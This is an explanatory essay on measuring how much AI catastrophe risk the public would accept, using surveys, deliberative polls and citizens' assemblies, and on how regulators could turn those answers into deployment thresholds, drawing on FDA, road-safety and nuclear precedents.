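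Most people have heard arguments about whether AI is moving too quickly, but hardly anyone has had to decide, before taking a survey, whether a 1% chance of catastrophe is acceptable. Their answer is likely to be a *constructed preference*, meaning that they form it while answering, so it depends on how the researcher asks. The answer can still reflect values they already hold. A respondent may care deeply about her children's safety and about curing disease, but still have to work out during the survey what chance of catastrophe those values would lead her to accept.

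Slovic and Lichtenstein used gambles to show that a constructed preference can change with the method of asking. In a later version of the experiment, people chose between an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40. Most chose the likely $4, but when asked what price they would sell each gamble for, most put a higher price on the unlikely $40. Setting a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Survey respondents could therefore rank two AI releases differently when choosing between them than when stating the highest risk they would accept from each.

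In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), Fischhoff contrasts two views of what surveys find. In the first, people already have an answer to almost any clear question, and the researcher's job is to ask it neutrally. In the second, people have only a few basic values and need help to work out what these imply in a new situation. The second view fits questions about acceptable AI risk better, but a researcher who helps people work out their answers can also steer them.

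### Testing the answers

Even without official records to compare the answers with, researchers can check whether the answers behave as real preferences should.

The simplest check is a *retest*, which means asking the same people the same question a few weeks later. If people who answer a yes-or-no question at random have an even chance of changing sides, then

share answering at random = 2 × share who change their answer

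A survey in which 15% changed sides could therefore contain 30% random answers. Some of those who switched may also have changed their minds for good reasons. A third round helps separate the two groups, because people with a new opinion should keep it, while those who answer at random will go on switching at the same rate.

Stable survey totals don't show that individuals' views are stable. The Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel, and the share who are more concerned than excited stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026. This suggests that overall opinion was steady, but the totals would be the same if a tenth of the public became more concerned each year while another tenth became less so.

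*Split wording* means randomly giving different versions of a question to different halves of a sample. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the wording. Comparing polls by separate companies can't establish that the wording caused a difference. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference of about 4.4 points or more is unlikely to be due to chance. A useful version for AI would offer one half Politico's choice between a pause and continuing, and the other half the same choice plus "slow down". Pew similarly switches the first two answer options for some respondents, so that any advantage from being listed first cancels out.

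Some wording changes barely affect the results. In June 2023 Elsey and Moss showed people a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They asked both whether people agreed with the statement and whether they supported it, and varied which question came first. An estimated 59% of adults agreed and 26% disagreed, while 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. More people were neutral on the support question. A result that barely changes between two reasonable wordings deserves more confidence, but "agree" and "support" are close in meaning, and a larger change in wording would have been a harder test.

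In a *scope* test, researchers vary the stated risk or harm by large amounts and check whether acceptance changes in the right direction. It is best to show different people different sizes. Someone who sees 1% and then 0.1% can easily tell that the second should get a more favourable answer, and may adjust it to appear consistent. That would show that she can compare two numbers, but not that either number would have affected her answer on its own.

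*Consistency* tests compare a person's answers to related questions. Anyone who accepts a 1% risk for some benefit should also accept a 0.1% risk for the same benefit, and nobody should think extinction is more likely than a catastrophe that includes it. Other conflicts are harder to judge. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so more than a third supported both. Those answers conflict if people wanted both at once, but not if they wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards. A follow-up question is needed to find out which they meant, and also to interpret the Australian answers on aviation safety and a 1% catastrophic risk.

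In the poll for *The Argument*, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, but nearly all of them left AI out of their top two political issues (25% of all voters gave both answers). Some may have used "likely" loosely. Others may expect extinction in the distant future, or believe that no politician can prevent it. A regulator would want to know which explanation applies, because only some of these people would support giving up other things to reduce the risk.

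Certainty is a poor guide even on questions of fact, so asking people how sure they are would be a poor substitute for these tests, though quicker. In a follow-up to the study of causes of death, people stated the odds that they had correctly picked the more common of two causes. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90% of the time. Three in ten gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, when in fact suicide was more common. Slovic and colleagues then gave a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds to another group, who were somewhat better calibrated but still much too confident.

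## What information and discussion change

If people form their answers during a survey, researchers can at least give them good information and arguments to consider. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, began developing this approach in the late 1980s and ran the first *deliberative poll* in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). The organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population and ask it the survey questions. Participants then study a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Finally, each participant answers the same questions again. Participants don't have to reach agreement, and the poll records their individual opinions before and after the process.

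*Citizens' juries*, which usually have one or two dozen members, and the larger *citizens' assemblies* also recruit and brief ordinary people, but their members draft a joint recommendation. Suppose 60 of 100 people would accept a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe and 40 would accept only one in a million. A deliberative poll would report both groups. An assembly might adopt the majority's limit, or it might agree on wording such as "the risk must be very low", which all 100 could accept but which would be too vague for a regulator to apply.

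### Americans discuss AI glasses

In November 2025, Meta and Fishkin's lab at Stanford held a deliberative poll on glasses with a built-in AI assistant, which Meta sells. The lab's report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) describes the 319 American participants as a representative sample and gives their age, gender, education and type of area. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts. Software moderated the video discussions, queued speakers and prompted quiet people to talk.

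The table shows some of the results. The people missing from each row placed themselves in the middle.

| Proposal | Support, before → after | Oppose, before → after | Don't know or no answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide when to record | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% |
| The user controls processing and recording | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% | 10.0% → 1.9% |
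| No rules on use in public | 35.8% → 24.3% | 47.9% → 64.5% | 8.3% → 0.4% |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 62.7% → 80.4% | 20.6% → 8.5% | 6.7% → 1.7% |
| People decide for themselves at work or school | 46.6% → 49.4% | 30.8% → 34.3% | 9.2% → 2.2% |

Some of these changes only reflect undecided people making up their minds. In the last row, support rose by almost 3 points overall but fell from 51.3% to 50.5% among people with an opinion. The first row shows a real shift, since opposition among people with an opinion rose from 63% to 76%.

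Participants also became more positive about AI's effect on their own lives, from 38.2% to 47.2%, while demanding more control over the glasses. People can become more positive about a technology and still set stricter conditions for accepting it, which a single question for or against AI would not show. Participants in a second forum that month also attached conditions to their support. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises the same findings without before-and-after figures.

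Through discussion, people learned more about the meaning of AI terms than about how AI works. The share who could pick out an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who could define a hallucination (a false statement that a language model presents as fact) rose from 38% to 55%. But only 13% knew what kind of data language models use, up from 12%, and fewer than half could say how AI models learn.

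### What a control group adds

Opinions can shift between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the event, such as a scandal in the news. Organisers can allow for this with a control group, which answers both surveys but doesn't attend:

effect of the event = change among participants − change in the control group

Meta's forum had a control group that took both surveys, but the lab's report compares the control group's opinions with the participants' only before the event, when the two groups gave similar answers on all but two proposals. That similarity makes it less likely that the participants were unusual to begin with, but it doesn't show how many would have changed their minds without the event. If opposition to constantly active glasses had also risen by 5 points in the control group, for example, the event would account for 13 of the 18 points in the table.

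Other deliberative polls have made fuller use of control groups. In October 2025 the Stanford lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. An earlier experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, summarised in CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, also surveyed a control group before and after. Its participants became more supportive of AI in public-sector decisions once they knew more about the specific uses. Neither event concerned the release of a general-purpose model.

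### Two assemblies and a missing number

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a citizens' assembly on AI that a Swiss technical university held for the country's French-speaking region. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* covers one on AI in public services in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia.

| | French-speaking Switzerland | North Rhine-Westphalia |
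|---|---|---|
| Dates | November 2025 | April to June 2026 |
| People invited at random | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Volunteered | 177 (2.5%) | 376 (7.5%) |
| Took part | 40 | 78 |
| Days of meetings | 4 | 8 |

The Swiss organisers measured how volunteering changed the sample. Of the 734 people who answered their first questionnaire, 44.0% had a university-level education and 11.2% placed themselves on the political right. Among the volunteers, the shares were 49.2% and 6.8%. The organisers then drew the 40 members by a weighted lottery, which brought the shares to 37.5% and 8.1%. But a lottery can correct only for traits the organisers have measured. The members voted regularly, and all had been willing to give up two weekends to talk about AI.

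They agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. No proposal sets a limit on risk. In the first questionnaire, 63% of them were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, but the proposals don't address that danger directly. The preamble comes closest, calling for limits on AI's ability to make decisions autonomously.

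Neither Meta's forum nor the Swiss assembly asked participants what level of risk was acceptable, and the other AI deliberations don't appear to have done so. The British innovation foundation Nesta came closest when it had members of the public assess the "social acceptability of the risks" of specific AI tools. The first was Consult, which helps officials sort responses to public consultations. According to Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report*, 144 people in 18 small groups weighed its benefits against its risks. They were judging the use of one modest tool, with no stated probability of disaster.

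There is no obvious reason a deliberative poll couldn't include such a probability. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are better suited to judging how much risk society should bear than to diagnosing technical incidents. The Program for Public Consultation (2024), an American research programme, has had people rate AI policies from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". Organisers could have participants use the same scale to rate one release at several levels of risk, before and after discussion. A participant's limit would be the highest level of risk at which they rated the release 5 or above, and organisers could see whether it had changed after discussion.

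National governments have been slow to hold assemblies on AI. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in its first interim report (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and had to repeat the recommendation in June 2026 (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). A global assembly of 105 people met online from January to March 2026, but it discussed food and climate (*Climate and food from a global perspective*). A citizens' track for global AI governance was still a proposal that March, and its supporters were planning a position paper (Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026)).

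### An evening at Harvard

Attendees at one event were asked about extinction, though it was a public lecture and not a deliberative poll. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a 13-minute talk, he argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

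*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the event's audience. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the event.

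The Harvard attendees' average estimate was already 50.5% before Soares spoke, and it rose to 56.9% after the event. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Enough attendees crossed 60% to move the Harvard median from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

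People who knew less about the subject moved more. The table leaves out the one person who had never heard the arguments.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

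The result for experts comes from only two people. The rest of the pattern is clear, but it has at least two explanations. Newcomers may have had the most to learn, or they may have been the easiest to persuade because they didn't know the counterarguments. Kestin and Soares note that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. They take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but a persuasive but wrong argument would also make people more confident.

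The study had no control group. The change took place in about an hour, so news can't explain it, but politeness might, since people had just listened to a speaker and could easily guess which way he hoped they would move. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the average for those who stayed overstates the talk's effect. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so its initial answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks. Kestin put counterarguments to Soares, but no second speaker defended them.

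A better test would randomly send half the audience to a sceptic's talk of the same length, then survey everyone again a month later. If estimates rose after one talk and fell after the other, most of the change would reflect who was speaking. This would still measure only perceived risk. The Harvard survey also included a question on whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority (93% agreed before and 96% after), but none on what risk people would accept in return for any benefit.

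### GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a public debate, called GM Nation?, on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, and more than 36,000 people sent in answers, most of them hostile to the technology.

*Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared these answers with those of a representative sample of the British public. The representative sample was less opposed, and many people in it were ambivalent. The original respondents had chosen to take part, and the large number of answers could not correct for the bias that self-selection introduces.

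But self-selection didn't produce all of the opposition. The organisers also recruited ten small groups of people who had not been involved in the issue, and gave them time to read about it between two meetings. These people came to see more possible benefits, for instance in medicine, but their doubts grew overall.

In March 2004 the government announced that it saw no scientific case for a blanket ban and would judge each crop separately. It approved one type of maize in principle, with conditions, but the maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks. The government opposed commercial growing of the beet and oilseed rape in its field trials. It based these decisions mainly on the trials and on scientific advice, so the debate did not decide the policy, even though almost no GM crops followed. The organisers had never settled how much weight the government would give to the debate's result.

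### Whoever writes the briefing

Information made people warier of GM crops and raised estimates of the risk of extinction in a Harvard study, but it made people more supportive of AI in the public sector. In Meta's forums from 2023 to 2025, all ten national samples asked about AI's effect on their lives became more positive, by between 1 and 12 points. Critics of deliberation say such differences arise because the person who writes the briefing steers the answer.

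The Swiss assembly shows why the worry is reasonable. The EPFL AI Center organised and helped fund it, and one of the centre's professors gave the introduction to AI and one of the main talks on the second day. The members then proposed lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL among the examples, and ended with a more favourable view of AI. This doesn't prove bias. In the questionnaire before the assembly, 57% had already expressed high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, so the members might have made the same proposal whoever the speakers were. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject can't easily tell what a speaker has left out.

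A briefing can steer people by which dangers it puts first, even if everything in it is true. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people for advocates who want the public to demand regulation. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about extinction had the least. Advocates are entitled to choose the message that works, but anyone writing a briefing has to justify which dangers they put first.

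Organisers can guard against bias in several ways. Experts on each side of the debate reviewed the full text of the Program for Public Consultation's survey to check that the briefing was accurate and that the arguments were the strongest each side makes, and the researchers made changes in response. In deliberative polls, participants put their own questions to experts who disagree with each other, so they can ask about things the briefing left out. Organisers can also ask participants about bias afterwards. At Meta's forum, 20% agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

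These safeguards seem to work reasonably well against slanted arguments. Meta's participants, for example, grew more opposed to glasses that start recording on their own, even though Meta sells smart glasses. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of online deliberation, links changes of opinion to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, which fits the view that participants don't simply absorb whatever they hear.

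The choice of options is harder to protect. Meta's participants could say who should control the glasses, but none of the main proposals was to keep them off the market. For a catastrophic risk, it is also unclear what a balanced presentation would be. If one expert puts the chance of disaster at 10% and another at 0.01%, giving each half an hour may suggest that specialists are evenly divided, but leaving one out would be worse. The organisers could show the distribution of many experts' estimates, but they would still have to decide who counts as an expert.

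The most convincing way to check how much it matters who wrote the briefing would be to have two opposing camps each write one. The organisers could then assign groups to the briefings at random. If 55% of people accept a given risk after one briefing and 50% after the other, the author matters little. If the figures are 70% and 30%, the answers mostly reflect which briefing people received.

### Small groups and the people outside them

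Deliberation takes far more of people's time than a survey. The Swiss assembly used 160 person-days and the German one 624, not counting staff and experts, while Elsey and Moss surveyed more than 2,500 Americans in a single day. The German assembly ran for nearly ten weeks, whereas OpenAI took only seven weeks to replace the model it had held back. So an assembly could help set a general limit in advance but couldn't review each release.

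High cost keeps the groups small. For a simple random sample of 40 people, the margin of error on an evenly split question is 15 points, and for Nesta's 144 it is 8. The real uncertainty is larger, because people who talk to one another stop being independent. One forceful speaker can move a whole table. A standard formula adjusts for this:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here *m* is the size of each group and *r* measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how alike the opinions within a group become. Nesta's groups averaged eight people. If *r* were 0.1, the 144 participants would give about as much precision as 85 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow to almost 11 points.

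Software can make deliberation cheaper, and *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) examines whether automated moderation could spread the benefits of deliberation from small samples to the wider public. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described parts of a deliberation to 1,850 Germans and randomly varied whether a human or an AI would carry them out. People were less interested in joining if an AI would do so, and the effect was stronger among those who saw AI as risky. A poll about AI risk that uses an AI moderator may therefore lose some of the most worried people before it starts.

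An even cheaper option is to have each person talk to a language model instead of other participants. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes an experiment in which more than 4,000 Americans discussed topics from earlier deliberative polls, such as tax reform, with one of six models, while a control group chatted about travel. People's views tended to shift in the same directions as they had in the polls. But if the question were whether to release an AI model, a chatbot developer would be supplying the briefing, the expert and the discussion partner.

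Discussion is meant to change participants' views, so even a large, cheap and perfectly balanced event leaves them thinking differently from the public they came from. Fishkin argues that the second survey shows what the public would think if everyone had the same chance to learn and talk. But nearly everyone will have to live with the decision without ever having that chance. Suppose 30% of a sample accept a one-in-10,000 risk before the event and 65% accept it afterwards. The later judgement may be better considered, but a regulator who adopted that limit would be imposing a risk that most people currently reject.

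## Turning survey answers into a deployment decision

After choosing whether to use the answers people gave before or after discussion, a regulator still has to turn those personal limits into a decision about one model. One natural way to do this has four steps. First, experts estimate the risk and benefits of releasing the model. Second, the public says how much risk it would accept for those benefits. Third, a rule combines people's limits into one and compares it with the experts' estimate. Fourth, a body that answers to the public, such as a regulator or a legislature, makes the decision. Fischhoff proposed something similar for hazardous technologies in 1994. Citizens would help write general standards for acceptable trade-offs, and scientists would apply them to each technology.

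The first step can fail because the estimates are too uncertain. If the public's limit is 0.1% and one expert puts the risk at 0.01% and another at 1%, the decision depends on which expert the regulator believes. The company also has a reason to report a low number, and Koessler and colleagues point out that uncertain estimates make this easy. They suggest having different assessors estimate different parts of the risk. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it, so that no assessor controls the total.

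The second step can fail because the public's number and the experts' number refer to different things. American regulators used to limit the risk from each of three hazards of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. AI regulators would need similar bookkeeping. Suppose people accept a 0.1% risk from advanced AI as a whole, but the regulator applies that limit to each release. After 20 independent releases at the limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

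1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

which is 20 times what people accepted. The survey and the risk estimate must also cover the same period and the same kinds of harm.

The last step can fail if officials ignore the survey, or if they avoid responsibility for the decision by saying that the public chose the risk. The British government did not decide in advance how much weight to give its public debate on genetically modified crops, so it could have done either.

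### Five people and one limit

The third step may matter more than the others, even though it looks like simple arithmetic. Suppose five people say what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for the same benefits. Mona and Nils accept none, Olga accepts 0.1%, Pedro 1% and Rosa 10%.

| Rule | Limit | Who accepts a risk at that limit | Limit if Rosa says 50% instead |
|---|---|---|---|
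| Mean of the five answers | 2.22% | Rosa | 10.22% |
| Median, or a simple majority | 0.1% | Olga, Pedro and Rosa | 0.1% |
| At least four of five must consent | 0 | Everyone | 0 |

The mean produces a limit that four of the five people reject. Rosa's answer alone makes up 90% of the total, and she could raise the limit further by exaggerating, which wouldn't change the median. The geometric mean, which reduced the influence of extreme answers in the 1978 study of 30 activities, gives 0 here. A single answer of zero makes the whole product zero, so one person who refuses all risk sets the limit for everybody.

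Each rule has merits. The mean reflects how much more risk Rosa would take than Olga, and Rosa may have a child with an incurable disease. The median gives everyone one vote, but it lets three people impose a risk on two who refused it. Requiring four of five to agree protects those two, but it also lets them deny the other three a technology that might have saved their lives. More survey data will not show which of these outcomes is worst, because people who agree on what all five respondents said can still disagree about when a majority may endanger a minority. A regulator could ask the public which rule it prefers, but she would also need a rule for combining those answers.

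The result also depends on how researchers interpret an answer of zero. Mona and Nils may refuse any risk on principle, or they may share Ben's limit of one in a million but have had no way to enter it. If they share Ben's limit, the four-of-five rule gives a limit of one in a million, and some releases could pass.

Fischhoff's own rule is stricter than any in the table. He would call a technology acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He contrasts this with the usual cost-benefit test, which a project can pass if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. But giving everyone a veto encourages people to demand more than they need. Fischhoff therefore wants the standard to reflect "reasonable" values, and would leave out, for example, people who risk malnutrition to avoid traces of pesticide or who routinely pass up cheap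 precautions. One of his options is to exclude the same share of people from each end of the range of values.

With five people, dropping one at each end removes Mona and Rosa. Nils still refuses, so the limit is still 0. To raise it, the regulator would have to declare two people in five unreasonable, which is hard to reconcile with excluding only those far outside the normal range. Changing the deal is another option under Fischhoff's rule. If Nils would accept a small risk in return for free treatment or a share of the profits, the release could become acceptable to him without anyone overruling him. This won't work if he refuses on principle.

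### A survey that reached a regulator

The closest precedent for using such answers comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worked with the research firm RTI Health Solutions on a choice experiment about weight-loss devices (González, Johnson and colleagues, 2013, *Patients at the Center of Regulatory Decisions*). In an online survey, 540 American adults whose body mass index was, or had once been, at least 30 judged hypothetical devices that differed in effectiveness, risk of side effects, surgery required and limits on diet.

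The researchers used the choices to calculate the maximum acceptable risk of death for a given weight loss, and the smallest weight loss that would justify a given risk. The answers passed a scope test. The researchers also built a spreadsheet in which a reviewer can describe a device using the features in the survey and get the benefit needed to offset its risks, with a confidence interval. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a device with a 0.01% risk of death if it helped them lose about 10% of their body weight and keep it off for five years. More cautious patients would require a larger benefit.

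The survey played a part in the approval of the Maestro system, an implant that blocks signals in the vagus nerve to make people feel full sooner. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM* reproduces the FDA's summary of the trial, which assigned 162 people to the working device and 77 to a sham one. After a year, the device group had lost 24.4% of their excess weight (the weight above a BMI of 25) and the sham group 15.9%. The researchers aimed to show an advantage of at least 10 percentage points but found 8.5. They also missed their other main goal, which was for 55% of the device group to lose at least a fifth of their excess weight; 52.5% did. Serious problems related to the device or its implantation affected 3.7% of that group, well below the 15% limit, and nobody died.

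Even so, most of the FDA's advisory panel supported approval in June 2014, and the agency approved the device on 14 January 2015. According to The Hospitalist, the FDA said it had relied on the panel's advice, the trial and the patient survey, in which "a group of patients would accept risks associated with this surgically implanted device". RTI International's *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* calls this the first approval in which the FDA considered evidence on patient preferences. As reported, the FDA didn't say how much the survey counted. It may have tipped the decision or only added support for a device the panel had already backed.

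A rough calculation suggests how the survey and the trial fit together. The average patient had a BMI of 40.9, so about 39% of their weight was excess:

24.4% × 0.39 ≈ 9.5% of body weight

This is just short of the 10% that a risk-tolerant patient would want at a 0.01% risk of death. But the sham group lost about 6% without a working device, so the treatment itself added only about 3%. The trial data covered 18 months, not five years. None of the 157 people who received the working implant died, but the true risk of death could still have been almost 2% (3 ÷ 157, a standard approximation for the upper limit). The survey gave reviewers a clear benchmark, but the trial alone couldn't show whether the device met it.

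The FDA addressed part of this uncertainty after approval by requiring the manufacturer to follow at least 100 patients for five years, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA approves new obesity device*. Papadia (2026), in *From Approval to Evidence*, still calls the trial's results equivocal and warns that people who want a less invasive treatment may accept higher long-term risks on incomplete information. Surveying people's preferences can't make up for weak evidence about what a product does.

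The practice has nevertheless spread. The FDA issued guidance on patient preferences in 2016, although *A Proposed Framework for Patient-Focused Policy* criticizes it for not explaining how to collect suitable data or exactly what kind the agency will accept. Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss*, ran a choice experiment on artificial limbs to inform the agency's decisions. European regulators seem more reserved. In interviews for *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies*, they said they seldom receive such studies from companies and don't consider them systematically.

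### Patients can say no

The FDA could avoid having to combine the five people's limits. JD Supra's *Power to the Patients* quotes an agency blog post explaining that the FDA may approve a device for a particular group if "a subset of well-informed patients" would value its benefits more than its risks. If our five people were patients and a device carried a 1% risk of death, Pedro and Rosa could have it, while Mona, Nils and Olga would decline. The regulator would need only to know that some informed people would choose the device, and to make sure the label describes who they are.

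An AI release with a 1% chance of catastrophe would expose all five people to that risk. If a regulator copied the FDA's rule and approved the release because a subset of the public accepted it, Rosa could set the risk for everyone else.

Reviewers of the Maestro system also had a trial with a sham group, but nobody can run such a trial on the end of civilisation. Patients can change their minds about an implant, too. Surgeons removed 13 in the first year, some because of pain and others because the patient wanted it out. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but doing so would help little after the model had contributed to a disaster.

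The precedent fits some uses of AI much better than others. If a chatbot gives legal advice only to people who ask for it, and its mistakes mostly harm them, a regulator could measure its error rate and let informed users decide whether to accept it.

### What Britain asks people and what officials decide

Road safety is closer to the AI case, because a pedestrian can't opt out of other people's driving. When British officials decide whether a safer junction is worth its cost, they use a *value of preventing a fatality* derived from survey answers. The idea is to add up what many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk. If a million people would each pay £2 to cut their chance of dying by one in a million, they would together pay £2 million for a change that prevents one death on average.

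In the late 1990s a team including the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes tried to measure this value by asking people directly what they would pay for safer roads. Answers often barely changed with the size of the reduction in risk, so the same people could imply very different values for a life, depending on which reduction the survey described. The team concluded that the direct method was unreliable and broke the question into easier parts. They asked 167 people how much they would pay to avoid a described injury, then used standard gambles to compare that injury with death. Someone who would pay £10,000 to avoid the injury and considers death 100 times as bad implies a value of £1 million. The new method worked better, but the results still varied with how the team linked the injury to death and how they treated extreme answers. The government settled on a figure of about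 £1 million at the prices of the time.

Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and as "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A survey-based value of preventing a death can help here by expressing the benefit in money. Suppose a new cooling system costs £50 million and would prevent ten deaths on average. At £2 million a life, the benefit is £20 million. The cost is two and a half times as high, and an official still has to judge whether that is grossly disproportionate. Public preferences thus affect how much operators spend on safety between the limits that officials set.

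Official limits may be no more consistent than survey answers. Regulators in many industries use one in a million a year as the limit for the risk to an individual, possibly because they copied each other. But Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people varies 100,000-fold by industry and country, from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

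Whether AI falls within the British limits also depends heavily on which experts' forecasts are used. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' estimates implied about 629,000 expected deaths a year, and the AI specialists' estimates implied 4.48 million. Among 8 billion people, that is a yearly risk per person of about 1 in 12,700, just inside the middle band, or 1 in 1,800, well into the unacceptable one. The comparison is rough, since the limits apply to a single plant and the forecasts to all AI up to 2100. Regulators also often set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

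### Ways into a decision about AI

Koessler and colleagues describe where a public limit could enter the process that AI companies already use. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, and public judgements belong at this stage. Analysts then model how an ability of the AI system could lead to harm. They set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the risk threshold unless the company added safeguards.

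As an invented example, suppose the public accepts at most a 0.2% yearly increase in the chance of a successful biological attack, and analysts expect four groups a year to attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than

0.2% ÷ 4 = 0.05 percentage points

Testers would look for the level of biological skill at which a model gives attackers the maximum allowed help. If analysts expected 40 groups of attackers instead of 4, that allowance would be ten times smaller, just as it would be if the public accepted only a tenth as much risk. A company could therefore loosen the test by assuming fewer attackers, without changing the public's limit.

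For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. If a threshold is crossed, the company might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, which could have a veto. They also discuss using two thresholds, as British nuclear regulation does. A survey could suggest both. The upper one might be the risk that most people refuse whatever the benefit, and the lower one the risk that nearly everyone accepts. Officials would then need to use their own judgement mainly for releases in between, where the public is divided. This seems more honest than reducing a wide range of opinions to one number, although someone still has to decide what "most" and "nearly everyone" mean.

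Survey answers could also inform decisions under European law. The AI Act requires someone to judge whether the remaining risk of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, is acceptable. A survey about such a system could ask about specific errors with known rates. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act instead expects measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, commits the companies that sign it to define and justify their criteria for accepting a systemic risk. Those criteria rest mainly on capabilities, but a company could justify them with evidence of what the public would tolerate.

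The companies' own safety frameworks would be the quickest route, since a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored describes a way to consult the public about acceptable risk. This route is also the easiest to abuse. A company that surveyed our five people could truthfully announce that the public accepts an average risk of 2.22%. To prevent this, an outside body would have to set the question, the sample and the rule before anyone saw the answers.

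It would be more natural for a government agency to run the whole process. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. It reports that in those four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, and companies must show that their products meet it. No government appears to have used a survey to set a limit on AI risk yet. The European aviation agency's planned survey on AI comes fairly close, although the agency won't use the results to decide approvals.

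### Releases every few weeks

Any such process would have to keep up with the companies. OpenAI took only seven weeks to replace the model it held back in September 2026. Researchers can collect answers online in a day, but they need much longer to design the questions, test them and have opposing experts check the background information. For medical products, *Designing a Patient Preference Study on Subcutaneous Medical Devices* recommends consulting regulators early and repeatedly, and notes that logistical problems already delay the FDA's advice.

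The FDA's obesity survey suggests a solution. González and colleagues presented its results in November 2013, 14 months before the agency approved the Maestro system. The survey covered a whole class of devices, so reviewers could enter a new device's features into the spreadsheet without running another survey. An AI regulator could likewise ask in advance about many combinations of risk and benefit and repeat the survey every year. It could then compare each new model's risks and benefits with the latest answers in an afternoon.

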